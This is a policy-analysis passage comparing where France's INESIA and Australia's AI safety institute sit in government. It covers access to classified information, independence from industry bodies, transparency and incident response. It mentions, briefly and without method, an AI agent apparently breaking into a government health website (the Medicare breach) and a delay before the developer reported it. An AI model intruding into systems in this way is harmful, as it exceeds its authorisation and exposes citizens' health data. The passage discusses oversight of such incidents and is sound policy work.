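The clearest advantage of placing INESIA under the defence secretariat, SGDSN, is access to government secrets. SGDSN sets the government's rules on classified information, and ANSSI already investigates attacks by foreign states, so ANSSI's staff can compare a test result with what they know about attackers. The Australian institute has a team that deals with the intelligence community, but it has to request information as an outsider. Security clearances in either country don't give access to AI companies' secrets, so INESIA depends on the developers' cooperation or the EU's powers for those.

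The two institutes are more alike in their **independence** than their parent bodies suggest. In both countries, an economic body that wants the AI industry to grow helps run the institute. INESIA might have to criticise models from France's national champion, Mistral AI, though SGDSN can act as a counterweight to the enterprise directorate. Australia has no developer of that size to protect, but its review urged the government to attract frontier AI companies to the country, and the industry department would be a natural choice for that job.

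Australia has been far more open than France, though more because of freedom of information law and a persistent senator than because of the industry department. The public can read the institute's budget, team structure and early plans, although officials removed passages under exemptions that include national security and Cabinet business. The public can also follow the government's handling of the Medicare breach almost hour by hour, but the Prime Minister kept the review itself private. An institute inside a defence secretariat would probably have to withhold much more of its work on security grounds, and outsiders would find it harder to notice when ministers ignored a warning.

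On paper, France's arrangement is faster. If an agent broke into a French health website, the agency that ran it would call ANSSI, which belongs to the same organisation as the crisis planners and helps run INESIA. In Australia, news of such a break-in took nine days to pass from Services Australia to the defence portfolio, and then to Home Affairs, the Prime Minister's office and the industry department. The Australian government could cheaply avoid most of that delay by giving AI companies a single contact point, open at all hours, that alerts ASD and the institute together. Neither country's placement of its institute would have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI sent its email.
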